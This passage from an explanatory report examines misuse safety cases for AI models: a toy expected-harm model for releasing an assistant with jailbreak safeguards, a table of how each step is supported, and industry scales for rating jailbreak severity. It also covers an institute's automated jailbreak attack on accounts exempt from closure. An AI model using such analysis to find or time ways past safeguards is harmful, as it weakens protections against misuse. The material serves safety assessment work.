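With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage from each success, the expected harm is $60 million a year with no assistant, $620 million with an unguarded one and $120 million with a guarded one. The guarded one therefore adds $60 million a year. If T is $100 million, the developer can release the guarded assistant.

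The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well. An expert who expects 30 attempts a year instead of 10 would estimate $180 million from the same tests, and the developer couldn't release the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can choose them all conservatively.

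A universal jailbreak that becomes public reduces the extra time E(r) to almost nothing. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps paying people to look for jailbreaks after release, retrains every 24 hours, and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. In the invented example, a month without effective safeguards would raise that year's added harm from $60 million to about $102 million, just over the threshold. This calculation leaves out the time novices need to make use of a new jailbreak. When Clymer and colleagues included that time in a simulation, the risk took three months to cross their threshold, so correction within a month was quick enough. They leave open how to make such a case for harms that need only a few days or a few requests.

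The steps in the argument rest on very different kinds of support:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Bound on the attacker's success for given p0, q and b | Proof, but no test can show that p0 is small enough |
| Limits on detecting attacks spread over unlinked accounts | Proof, for defences that have only the service's records |
| Share of real traffic that the classifier flags | Measurement |
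| Effect of retraining on known strategies | Measurement |
| Hours that testers need to get past the safeguards | Measurement, for those testers and requests |
| Time needed to replace a closed account | Measurement, adjusted by judgement for illegal methods |
| Requests represent real misuse, and testers are better than novices | Judgement, with some evidence from how the developer hires and pays testers |
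| Number of attempts, their length and the damage | Judgement |
| Expected harm, given all these inputs | Calculation |
| Correction within a month | The developer's promise |

The safety case doesn't use the first row. It replaces the best possible attacker with novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and assumes that the paid testers are more skilled than these novices. This makes the problem manageable, but any novice can use a jailbreak that a skilled attacker publishes. The developer keeps searching the internet and black markets to catch such jailbreaks, so the argument depends on finding them quickly as well as on the hours measured before release.

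### Rating how easy a jailbreak is to find

Once someone has found a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgent it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose in November 2026. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then.

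Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools and 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
- Capability scope is 0 if the jailbreak works for only one action or target and 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack.
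- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to guide the model throughout and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes very heavy spending on queries, special access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds them into a final rating from low to critical, with capability gain limiting how far the other scores can move it. Adding the scores makes sense if each step on a scale multiplies the risk by a similar factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers. Anthropic intends its own draft scale, from July 2026, to work roughly this way, with each level several times more serious than the last. It is a matter of judgement whether a step from 1 to 2 in ease of discovery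 multiplies the risk as much as a step in capability gain.

The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack shows that the discovery score can be hard to assign. The queries cost about $330, which is not heavy spending, but the attack ran on accounts exempt from closure, which is a form of special access. If an ordinary attacker could replace closed accounts cheaply, a score of 0 would be too low. Anthropic's draft bases the score on different evidence, and a jailbreak scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The institute's attack would meet both conditions, since it took months to develop and the institute withheld the working jailbreaks.
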